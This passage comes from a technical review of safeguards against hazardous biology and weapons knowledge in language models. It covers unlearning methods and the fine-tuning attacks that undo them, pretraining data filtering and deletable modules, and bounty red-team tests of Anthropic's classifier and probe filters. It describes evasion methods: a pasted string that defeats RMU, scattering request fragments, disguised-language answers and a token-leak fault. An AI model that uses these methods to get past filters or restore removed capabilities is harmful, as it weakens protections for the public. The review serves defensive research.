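TAR was by far the most robust to fine-tuning of the methods that Che and colleagues tested. Their strongest tampering attack raised the TAR model's hazardous biology score only from 28% to 36%. But the model had trouble writing fluent sentences, and it scored 1.2 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original model. Such a model is of little use to an attacker or anyone else, so its robustness has little value. Poor tuning by Che and colleagues is probably not the only cause of these problems, because they also tried the model that Tamirisa and colleagues had released.

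The training also takes a lot of computation, since every adjustment to the model requires a simulated attack first. Siddiqui and colleagues call the amount needed for such adversarial training prohibitive. They add that it protects only against attacks within the simulated attacker's abilities, and that small changes in an attack's settings can defeat it. For example, according to Deeb and Roger, TAR's own paper shows that it is vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a common technique that uses little computation because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged.

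RepNoise adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text to leave less information for fine-tuning to use. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a RepNoise model with a wide range of training settings and eventually matched the accuracy they got by fine-tuning the original model. An attacker who has downloaded a model can also try many settings.

### Copying the unlearned model into a new one

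If hidden knowledge stays in an unlearned model's weights, a developer could copy the model's behaviour into a new model and discard the old weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) proposes doing this through distillation, which trains a new "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student starts from random weights and is trained only on the teacher's outputs. If the unlearned teacher never expresses its hazardous knowledge, the student should not learn it, and later fine-tuning should have nothing to uncover.

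Sondej and colleagues describe distillation as effective but say it costs about as much as training a model from scratch. A developer with that budget could instead filter the training data and retrain, but filtering requires finding every hazardous document in the original data, which distillation avoids. Distillation also suits developers who already make small models by distilling large ones, since the only extra step is to apply unlearning to the large model first.

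The result depends on how well the teacher has unlearned. If it still gives correct hazardous answers to some questions, or assigns them higher probability than wrong ones, the student can learn from that. An attacker can also train the student on the subject using outside sources, as with any model whose weights they have.

### RepSelect

RepSelect aims for lasting removal at a much lower cost. Sondej and colleagues start from the same diagnosis as Xiao and colleagues, though the two teams did not reach it independently, because both build on the earlier filter by Sondej and Yang. RepSelect works as follows:

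1. It trains a temporary add-on to the model on the forget set, to draw out the unwanted knowledge or behaviour as strongly as possible.
2. It goes through the forget set once and adds up the weight changes that would make the model worse at predicting it.
3. It finds the strongest directions in this total, 512 by default, and shrinks them.
4. It applies the remaining change in a single step and discards the add-on.

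For the activations, the shrinking step is

a′ = a − Σ (1 − λ_min/λᵢ) ⟨a, vᵢ⟩ vᵢ

where a is the list of activations, vᵢ is one of the 512 directions, λᵢ is that direction's strength and λ_min is the strength of the weakest of them. The term ⟨a, vᵢ⟩ is the amount of a that lies along vᵢ. A direction 50 times as strong as the weakest keeps 2% of its original size, while the weakest keeps all of it. RepSelect treats the other half of each weight change, the error signal from the model's output, in the same way.

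Sondej and colleagues tested whether this moves the unlearning update away from the directions that an attacker's fine-tuning changes. In the part of each weight update that they analysed, the 50 strongest directions accounted for 34% of a fine-tuning attacker's update, 33% to 41% of the updates from standard unlearning methods, and about 6% of RepSelect's update.

They then tested RepSelect on three models with 8 to 16 billion parameters. The attacker trained for ten passes through one set of hazardous facts, and the researchers measured the average probability the model gave to each token of the correct answers about other facts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the biology results were:

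| Method | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.0% | 16.8% |
| NPO | 13.7% | 14.8% |
| RepSelect | 2.0% | 3.8% |

Sondej and colleagues report that, across all models and subjects, RepSelect lowered the probability after the attack by 4 to 40 times as much as the best older method. Such ratios can make an improvement look larger than it is when the older method achieved almost nothing. Here NPO had barely unlearned anything even before the attack, because the comparison stopped every method once it had done a small, fixed amount of damage to the model's handling of ordinary text.

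RepSelect's advantage does not depend on that limit, however. When Sondej and colleagues allowed 30 times as much damage, the older methods stayed above 11% after the attack, while RepSelect fell to 0.5%. With the looser limit, RepSelect lowered MMLU from 71% to 49%, compared with a drop of less than 1 point at the original limit. A run takes 5 to 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

RepSelect was less successful at removing bad behaviour. Sondej and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B unlearn its tendency to give abusive answers about animals. Unlearning lowered the probability of such answers from 15.6% to 12.8%, but the attack then raised it to 17.8%. The same attack raised the probability to an even higher level in the original model, so the method still hindered the attacker.

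The team also tried several other attacks to recover the biology knowledge, testing them on only one or two of the three models. Fine-tuning on harmless biology text, fine-tuning on Wikipedia and quantisation recovered almost nothing. An attacker who knew how RepSelect works and trained only in the directions it uses recovered less than one who fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Putting five or ten worked examples in the prompt did not help either.

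The attacker in these tests had a few hundred short sentences about hazardous facts. Someone with thousands of scientific papers might do much better, although part of the gain would come from teaching the model new material. The tests also measure only recall of short answers. So far, the evidence comes from the people who invented RepSelect. RepNoise also looked robust until other researchers searched harder for attacks that worked, so RepSelect needs a similar independent search before a developer relies on it for an open-weight release.

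### Whether the tests are fair to hosted models

Most of these attacks require the model's weights, which users of a hosted model do not have. Li and colleagues designed RMU for models that attackers can reach only through prompts, and Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks need more access than that. Unlearning looks much better against attacks that use only prompts. The best of five prompt attacks raised the hazardous biology score by at most 8 points for seven of the eight methods that Che and colleagues tested.

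The results of those five attacks probably understate the danger, because none was designed to defeat a particular unlearning method. Łucki and colleagues built a string specifically for RMU, and it raised the RMU model's score by 24 points. Finding the string required access to the model's weights, but anyone can now paste it into a prompt.

Tampering tests can help developers judge how well a model would resist prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. On 64 of 65 unlearned models, the better of two types of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack that Che and colleagues tried. They repeated the comparison with a secret prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. A model that resists fine-tuning will therefore probably resist prompt attacks too.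 If fine-tuning does restore the knowledge, the model may still be safe when users can only send it prompts, but its developer has less reason to be confident of that.

Hosting a model also does not rule out tampering. A thief who copied the weights could run every attack described here, and some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models. Che and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ten training examples broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5. The ten harmless examples that undid RMU would have passed a screen for hazardous content, so a company that relies on unlearning would have to retest each customer's model after fine-tuning.

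## Experiments that train models without the hazardous material

Fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge because much of it remains in the model's weights. A developer can avoid this problem by removing the hazardous documents before training. Testing this approach is expensive because each version of the training data requires training a new model from scratch.

### How the filtering works

The most detailed public test comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered out hazardous biology as follows:

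1. A language model read papers from WMDP's biology forget set and listed technical terms that rarely appear in other texts.
2. A simple program searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and passed without further checks.
3. A classifier scored the remaining documents from 0 (harmless) to 1 (hazardous). This step can rescue a news story about an outbreak, for example, which may use the same terms as a hazardous paper.
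4. The team dropped documents that scored above a threshold and made up the loss with other text.
5. They trained a model from scratch on the filtered data and a twin on the same amount of unfiltered data.

They set the threshold at about 0.01, so the filter kept only documents that the classifier was almost certain were harmless. With a threshold of 0.5, it dropped less than 1% of the documents in the main stage of training. Even the most thorough version of the pipeline added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

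A filter with a low threshold removes nearly all hazardous text but also a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

### What the filtered models knew

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion formed a final stage with more specialist and instructional text. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage and 9.4% from the final one. Using the classifier in the final stage reduced the share removed there to 5.0%.

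| Filter | Hazardous biology, with options | Hazardous biology, without options | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Terms only, then classifier added in final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Terms and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

Both hazard tests use questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original biology set, so O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the version without options, they measure the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers instead of showing it the answers side by side.

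When the answer options were not shown, the filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the options were shown, they kept 50% to 58% of the unfiltered model's margin above chance. Some of that remaining margin may come from knowledge of ordinary biology, which can help a model rule out wrong answers, or from tricks for multiple-choice tests. Filtering barely changed general ability. The higher averages in the last two rows come mostly from one reading test, so they are weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

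The unfiltered model was also weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it reached 50% on the standard WMDP biology test, while the models in the unlearning experiments scored 64% or more before unlearning.

### How much fine-tuning they withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this training throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. This attack is harsher than Deeb and Roger's because it teaches the model the subject directly, and any model should eventually learn the subject this way.

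The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the computing power required would not stop many attackers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that good training data is harder to get, since WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure probably overstates the obstacle, because it also covered the test questions and the papers came from PubMed, a public database. An attacker would still need to know which papers to collect.

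Filtering and unlearning differ more clearly under harmless fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breakers in an unfiltered model, but it left the filtered models' hazard scores unchanged because they had no hidden knowledge to uncover. However, an attack on the models' activations worked surprisingly well on the filtered models when the test included the answer options. Adding circuit breakers made them more resistant to the attack.

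The team also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the model false biology. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers to include errors, then added the altered versions to the final stage of training. This often raised the hazard score. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false papers still taught the model the subject's vocabulary, which helped it guess.

### Anthropic's experiment

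Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because they measure it relative to chance, and the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. The effect was modest, the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to begin with, and the team did not test whether fine-tuning would reverse the effect.

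The experiment is more informative about classifiers. Chen and colleagues compared six classification methods on test documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, scoring 0.96 on a scale that penalises both missed documents and false alarms. It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used a much smaller trained classifier that scored 0.94. When they added Claude as a second check on that classifier, the resulting model's hazard score rose slightly instead of falling. Real web pages probably differ too much from the test documents, so a developer can't judge a filter by its classifier's test score alone.

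### Filtering individual words

Hazardous facts can appear in otherwise harmless documents, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. In one version, the model can read a flagged token but does not learn to predict it. In the other, a blank marker replaces the token, so the model cannot read it either.

They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology. With the blank markers, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents filtered instead, the fraction was only down to about 1/30. The models with token filtering scored near chance on two medical exams. They lost a little knowledge of biology but had no measurable loss in other subjects.

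Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as with RMU. With document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as much as with RMU, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest. The two experiments used different models, subjects and measures, so the advantage of filtering over unlearning is still hard to quantify.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but it was very sensitive to classifier errors. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some labels, even a small increase from a low error rate weakened the filter considerably. A developer can compensate by removing more text, though this somewhat reduces the model's general performance.

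One objection to filtering is that a model needs to know about a danger to refuse to help with it. Some evidence from toxic language supports this, since removing bad examples sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that toxicity is different because producing it takes no precise knowledge. Rathi and Radford tested the objection by training their models to refuse medical questions. The model with blanked-out tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more harmless questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. Whether filtering makes it harder to teach a model to refuse therefore seems to depend on how the developer filters.

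### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Another approach keeps the hazardous text in the training data but controls which parts of the model learn from it. The developer can then delete those parts. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the general method, and Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking.

For each text, training calculates a gradient for every weight, which indicates how to change that weight to predict the text better. In its simplest form, selective gradient masking changes each weight by

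−η × m × g

where g is the gradient, η is the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and m is either 1 or 0, depending on the weight and the text's label. When m is 0, the text cannot change that weight. Cloud and colleagues instead block signals on their way back through the network, which also disturbs the gradients of other weights.

Shilov and colleagues reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject and treat texts according to their labels:

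| Label | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | On | Reserved weights only |
| Harmless | Off | All other weights |
| Uncertain | On | All weights |

During training, the developer switches off the reserved weights for harmless text, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

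### Why this tolerates labelling errors

If a filter misses a hazardous document, the model learns from it as it would from any other text. With gradient routing, training on correctly labelled documents has already specialised the reserved weights in the subject. Those weights therefore respond strongly to a missed document on the same subject and store most of what the model learns from it. Cloud and colleagues call this "absorption".

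In one demonstration, researchers confined what a model learned from predicting the word "California" to one of the numbers that pass between its layers. After training, that number was also linked to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had given those words no special treatment.

Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model, whereas all of it would have with filtering. Leakage was lower in larger models, though even the largest was tiny.

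They then tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using Wikipedia's imperfect topic labels. One filter removed articles labelled as biology, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Selective masking removed more biology than either filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict one. Restoring the biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning after selective masking or the strict filter, and 50 steps after RMU. Selective masking also reduced the model's general knowledge by as much as losing 5% or 6% of the training computation would.

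Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues tested a related method in larger models in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They added a separate module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching modules on or off gives 16 versions of one model, while filtering would require 16 training runs. When half the data had no labels, an 800-million-parameter model without its modules predicted the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training. A model trained on filtered data predicted them as well as an ordinary model does 85% of the way through.

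This is good evidence that absorption helps when labels are missing at random. Real classifiers make more systematic mistakes: one trained on scientific papers might miss most lecture transcripts or most texts in Turkish. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question. The Wikipedia experiment is reassuring because its errors were natural, but it covered only one subject in a very small model.

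With complete labels, the modules worked about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models without the unwanted knowledge fell further behind ordinary models of the same size, but they were still better at the unwanted subjects than smaller ones. The fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens, far fewer than O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million, so it is weak evidence of how the modules would hold up against a determined attacker.

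### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Neither filtering training data nor using deletable modules can stop a model from using hazardous material in its prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) therefore conclude in *UnUnlearning* that content filters are still needed even after perfect removal of hazardous knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breakers mostly prevented this, but no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

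The test shows that filtered models can find an answer in a text, but the team designed the questions to be trivial for anyone holding the abstract, so it doesn't show that the models can plan a project from one. A person who already has the right paper may gain little from a model that repeats its contents. The greater concern is an agent that finds, compares and applies many papers by itself, which these experiments did not test.

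For a hosted model, this weakness can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter its model's training data and then give trusted researchers access to a database of the removed material.

### Inference from harmless facts

According to Casper and colleagues, it was still unknown in August 2026 whether filtered models can piece together hazardous knowledge from harmless documents in practice.

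The closest evidence comes from GPT-2, an early language model. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained it on documents selected to be in English, but it picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them. This shows that a model can learn from fragments that a filter misses, but not that it can derive a dangerous method from ordinary chemistry.

Filtering may work better or worse as models grow. In Rathi and Radford's experiments and in Roland and colleagues', it became more effective in larger models. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend may reverse once models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful documents in the training data. The number of documents needed for an attack stayed roughly constant as models grew, which suggests that larger models need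 more accurate filters. Models of 5 billion parameters reason far less well than the leading ones, so their results are especially weak evidence about what the leading models could infer.

### The useful science that goes too

A filter can make a model worse at subjects close to the filtered material without lowering its scores on general tests. Chen and colleagues found that an overly strict filter mainly harmed performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, although the threshold they chose avoided a significant loss. Filtering did little damage to biology performance in Rathi and Radford's models, but those models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, and tests on models that small can't show whether filtering would make a leading model worse at designing vaccines.

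With better classifiers, filters would discard less harmless text, but better classifiers would not help with a paper that is useful for both vaccines and weapons. Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to separate two abilities that overlap heavily. Modules at least let a developer keep virology for a vetted laboratory and switch it off for everyone else. A developer who used filtering alone would have to train two models to do the same.

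### Models of biological sequences

Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model from 2025, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. Wei and others later fine-tuned it on viral sequences and found that some of the missing ability returned quickly. Casper and colleagues cite Wei and others as evidence that filtering out a niche scientific topic gives less durable protection than filtering out a whole field.

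Part of the reason may be that viruses use the same genetic code as the organisms they infect, so a model trained on other genomes has already learned much of what it needs to model viral ones. The missing data is also easy to identify and often public. An attacker can download viral genomes from a database that labels them by species, whereas teaching a language model about weapons requires finding the relevant papers.

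### What developers disclose

OpenAI says in the documentation for its open-weight model that the company removed harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity, from the training data before training, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering in 2025 explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that companies keep such details private for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns.

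Filtering "for safety" can also be much narrower. Before training Beam, its developers removed personal data and sexual content but left detection tailored to individual harms for future work (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Deletable modules are further from use. Anthropic, which collaborated on Roland and colleagues' research, has not applied them to its production models and is unsure whether it ever will.

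The public experiments stop at 6.9 billion parameters, so outsiders cannot tell how well filtering works in the models people use. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies already treat filtering as a robust solution, and expects even aggressive filtering to fail as models become more capable.

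## Red-team tests of input and output filters

Input and output filters leave hazardous knowledge in the model, so they have to withstand people who keep rewording a request until something gets through. The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has described two generations of a filter against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and paid outsiders to attack both.

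### Written rules and synthetic examples

A classifier learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, produce most of these examples from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language about what the filter should allow and block. Their rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of school chemistry and of household chemicals, for instance, but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. They turn the rules into a filter as follows:

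1. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover every rule, and then writes answers to them.
2. Other steps multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks.
3. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new ones.
4. The team adds ordinary harmless requests and answers, so that the classifiers learn what to leave alone.
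5. The team fine-tunes two language models on the result, one to judge inputs and the other to judge outputs.

If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples.

The input classifier reads the request before the model answers. It also learns to block requests that set up a code for the rest of the conversation, because the output classifier might not be able to decode the answer.

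The output classifier has to work quickly, since chatbots display an answer while they are still writing it. It gives a new score after every token, and the system cuts off the answer as soon as the score passes a threshold. Let y be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and let p_t be the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that it is harmful. Training minimises

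λ × L_text − Σ over t of [y log p_t + (1 − y) log(1 − p_t)]

L_text is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which steadies training, and λ sets its weight. The sum grows when the classifier is confident and wrong. During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace p_t with the highest estimate so far, to match how the filter works in use, where one high score permanently stops the answer.

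### The first bounty test

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for security flaws, and about 183 actively took part. Each tester tried to find a single method to make the model answer ten questions about weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. The team estimated from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% range of about 3,200 to 7,400.

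The team graded each attack by comparing the answers it produced with those of a model without safeguards. One language model listed the key points in the unguarded answers, and another counted how many of them appeared in the answer the tester obtained. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded average.

None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When an answer had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report passed on more than five questions, and the best tester passed on six by combining several reports.

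The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable in a real product. The test shows that a filter this strict can hold off a few hundred motivated people.

The grading was imperfect too. In many of the best-scoring reports, red-teamers had reworded the questions until they were almost harmless, or had got the model to give very long answers that happened to contain enough of the key points. Sharma and colleagues think these answers were much less helpful to an attacker than their scores suggest. They also excluded a report that seemed to succeed on every question, because it relied on a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. Excluding it is reasonable when judging the classifier, but a real attacker could have used the fault too.

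### A version people could use

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and a much longer list of permitted topics. They tested it against automated jailbreaks, including types absent from its training data. The filtered system blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model's own refusals. The filters raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

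The figures that made the method look ready for use come from a different system than the one people had spent thousands of hours attacking. With the broader rules from the bounty test, the improved classifiers refused about 1.7% of traffic.

In a smaller experiment on a sample of prompts from the bounty test, the filters provided nearly all the protection. The attacks succeeded only 16% of the time on a model without safeguards, mainly because testers had changed the questions so much that the answers were often useless. Safety training reduced this to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and input and output classifiers together to 0.5%.

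### Reading the question and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed in this design. An attacker could scatter fragments of a request through a long, harmless-looking text, so that the request never appeared whole to the input classifier. An attacker could also get the model to answer in disguised language that looked innocent to a classifier without access to the question. Glukhov and colleagues had predicted attacks of this kind in their argument about coded answers.

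Disguises make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science exam fell from 74% to 32% under one attack that used a disguise and to 49% under another. This is a serious drawback for an attacker who needs reliable instructions, but the difference between the two scores suggests that a patient attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

The new design replaces both classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the request first and then checks the answer together with the request, in batches, as the model writes it. An attacker now has to find a disguise that the model can interpret but the classifier cannot, even though both process the same text. The new design uses about 50% more computation than the old one because a larger classifier reads the answers.

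### A cheap check before a costly one

To save computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the main one. The small classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the main classifier. Only the main classifier can block an answer, so the small one can raise many false alarms without annoying users. But it must not miss much, because the main classifier never checks what the small one doesn't flag, so the team set its threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests.

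The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the main one. If running the main classifier on all traffic costs 1 unit, the two-stage system costs 0.43 units, with 0.33 for the small classifier and 0.10 for the main one. The two-stage design, newer models, and faster software together made the system 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier. The small classifier now accounts for 77% of the cost, so making it cheaper would save the most.

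### Probes on the model's own activations

The final system screens traffic with a linear probe, which reads the activations that the guarded model produces anyway. After each token t, the probe calculates

z_t = w · a_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here a_t is the list of activations from all the model's layers, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. The result p_t is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. A z of 0 gives a p_t of 50%, a z of 2 gives 88%, and a z of −2 gives 12%.

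The probe takes very little compute because it needs only one multiplication and one addition per activation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

With a simple probe of this kind, a single odd token can cause a spike in z and cut off a harmless answer, so the team averages z over 16 tokens during training. If one token scores 10 and the other 15 score −2, the average is −1.25 and the estimate is 22%, whereas the spike alone would have given nearly 100%. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which takes less memory.

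The other mistake comes from the labels, which apply to whole exchanges. A harmful answer often opens with a harmless sentence, and ordinary training would teach the probe to be suspicious of that sentence. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply the loss at each position by

weight_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ over all positions s of e^(z̄_s/τ)

where z̄ is the averaged score and τ, which they set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. Suppose a harmful exchange has just three positions, with scores of −4, −4 and 2. Their weights are 0.25%, 0.25% and 99.5%, so training hardly penalises the probe for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the position with the highest score also gets the most weight, which punishes the probe heavily for any confident false alarm.

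On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-team tests, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the small classifier and almost as well as the main one. Averaging the probe's score with the main classifier's worked better than either alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes. The team chose the best weights for this average using the same data on which it reported results, but equal weights did nearly as well, so reusing the data probably made little difference.

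The larger uncertainty is how well probes work on unfamiliar text. This experiment used old attacks that nobody had adapted to the probe, and the team cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens. Length matters because existing types of probe do not generalize from short inputs to long ones, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. New types of probe solved the length problem, but handling other changes, such as conversations with many turns, also required more varied training data. Google now uses probes in the public versions of its Gemini models.

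*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tested probes only on benchmarks absent from their training data. Adding a short instruction for the model to classify the input made the probes consistently better at detecting malicious requests. Even an instruction with no real criterion helped them rank harmful requests above harmless ones. Naming the real criterion gave better precision at low false positive rates, which matter most in practice. The benchmarks were all chat-style text, so the result may not extend to records of an agent's tool calls.

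### The final system

In Anthropic's final design, the probe monitors every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, the main classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If a disguised answer scores −1 on the classifier but 3 on the probe, the combined score is 1.2, which corresponds to a 77% probability of harm. An attacker therefore has to fool the probe alone, or fool the two on average.

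Throughout December 2025, Anthropic ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. It used about one-eighth as much computation as the two-stage system and about one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier.

### Counting vulnerabilities

Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to attack all four designs, including the old one with separate input and output classifiers. They followed the method of the earlier bounty test but used eight target questions. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it drew passing answers to more than five of them. An answer again passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. Top rewards ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. The team then calculated the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per tester query. They excluded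 accounts that the filter had refused 5% of the time or less, since those testers may have been using the free access for something else.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% range | Relative cost | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 | 150 | 0.038% |
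| Two-stage | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final, with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The ranges, which are simple calculations from the counts, all overlap. At the old system's rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, so the case for the exchange classifier over the old design depends on the difference between four expected vulnerabilities and two found. If the two designs were equally weak, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time.

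Together, the three newer designs had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If all four designs were equally weak, the old one would do as badly as it did only about one time in twenty. This is moderate evidence that reading the question and answer together helps. There is almost no evidence that the final system is more robust than the two-stage one. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries to the final system, and at the two-stage system's rate they would be expected to find one or two. The evidence that the final system saves a lot of computation compared with the two-stage one is much stronger.

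The ranges understate the uncertainty because they treat every query as an independent attempt. A tester may refine one attack over thousands of queries, and one talented person may find several attacks. Counting queries also makes a system look safer when unskilled attackers send it many of them. The final system received 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours of work, or nearly two a minute, so scripts probably sent a large share.

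Conditions also changed between tests. The four systems guarded three models, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifier's strength matters far more than the model it guards. For the last two systems, they replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward, and gave testers the old questions with their grading criteria for practice. The practice material and larger reward should have made attacks easier to find, which would make the newer systems stronger than their rates indicate. But the new questions may have been harder to answer.

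Four attacks got the old system to answer all eight questions, and the testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. One attack did the same against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. None did against the two-stage system, but its high-risk vulnerabilities took only 33 hours to find on average. The only one in the final system took 30 hours, which is a small part of the work for a group planning a biological weapon.

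### What "no universal jailbreak" means here

Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. They count only attacks that answered all eight questions, though elsewhere they define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of them. By that definition, the one high-risk vulnerability was universal, since it worked on at least six. The stricter count has some value, because an attacker who gets six of eight answers may still lack a step they need, but a reader could easily take the claim to mean that no attack worked on a majority of the questions.

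Red-team results for the two-stage system depended on who was attacking. No tester in the bounty programme found an attack that answered all eight questions in enough detail. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme therefore measures what its participants can do in the time they choose to spend. The paper gives no comparable result from experts outside the programme for the final system.

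### False alarms

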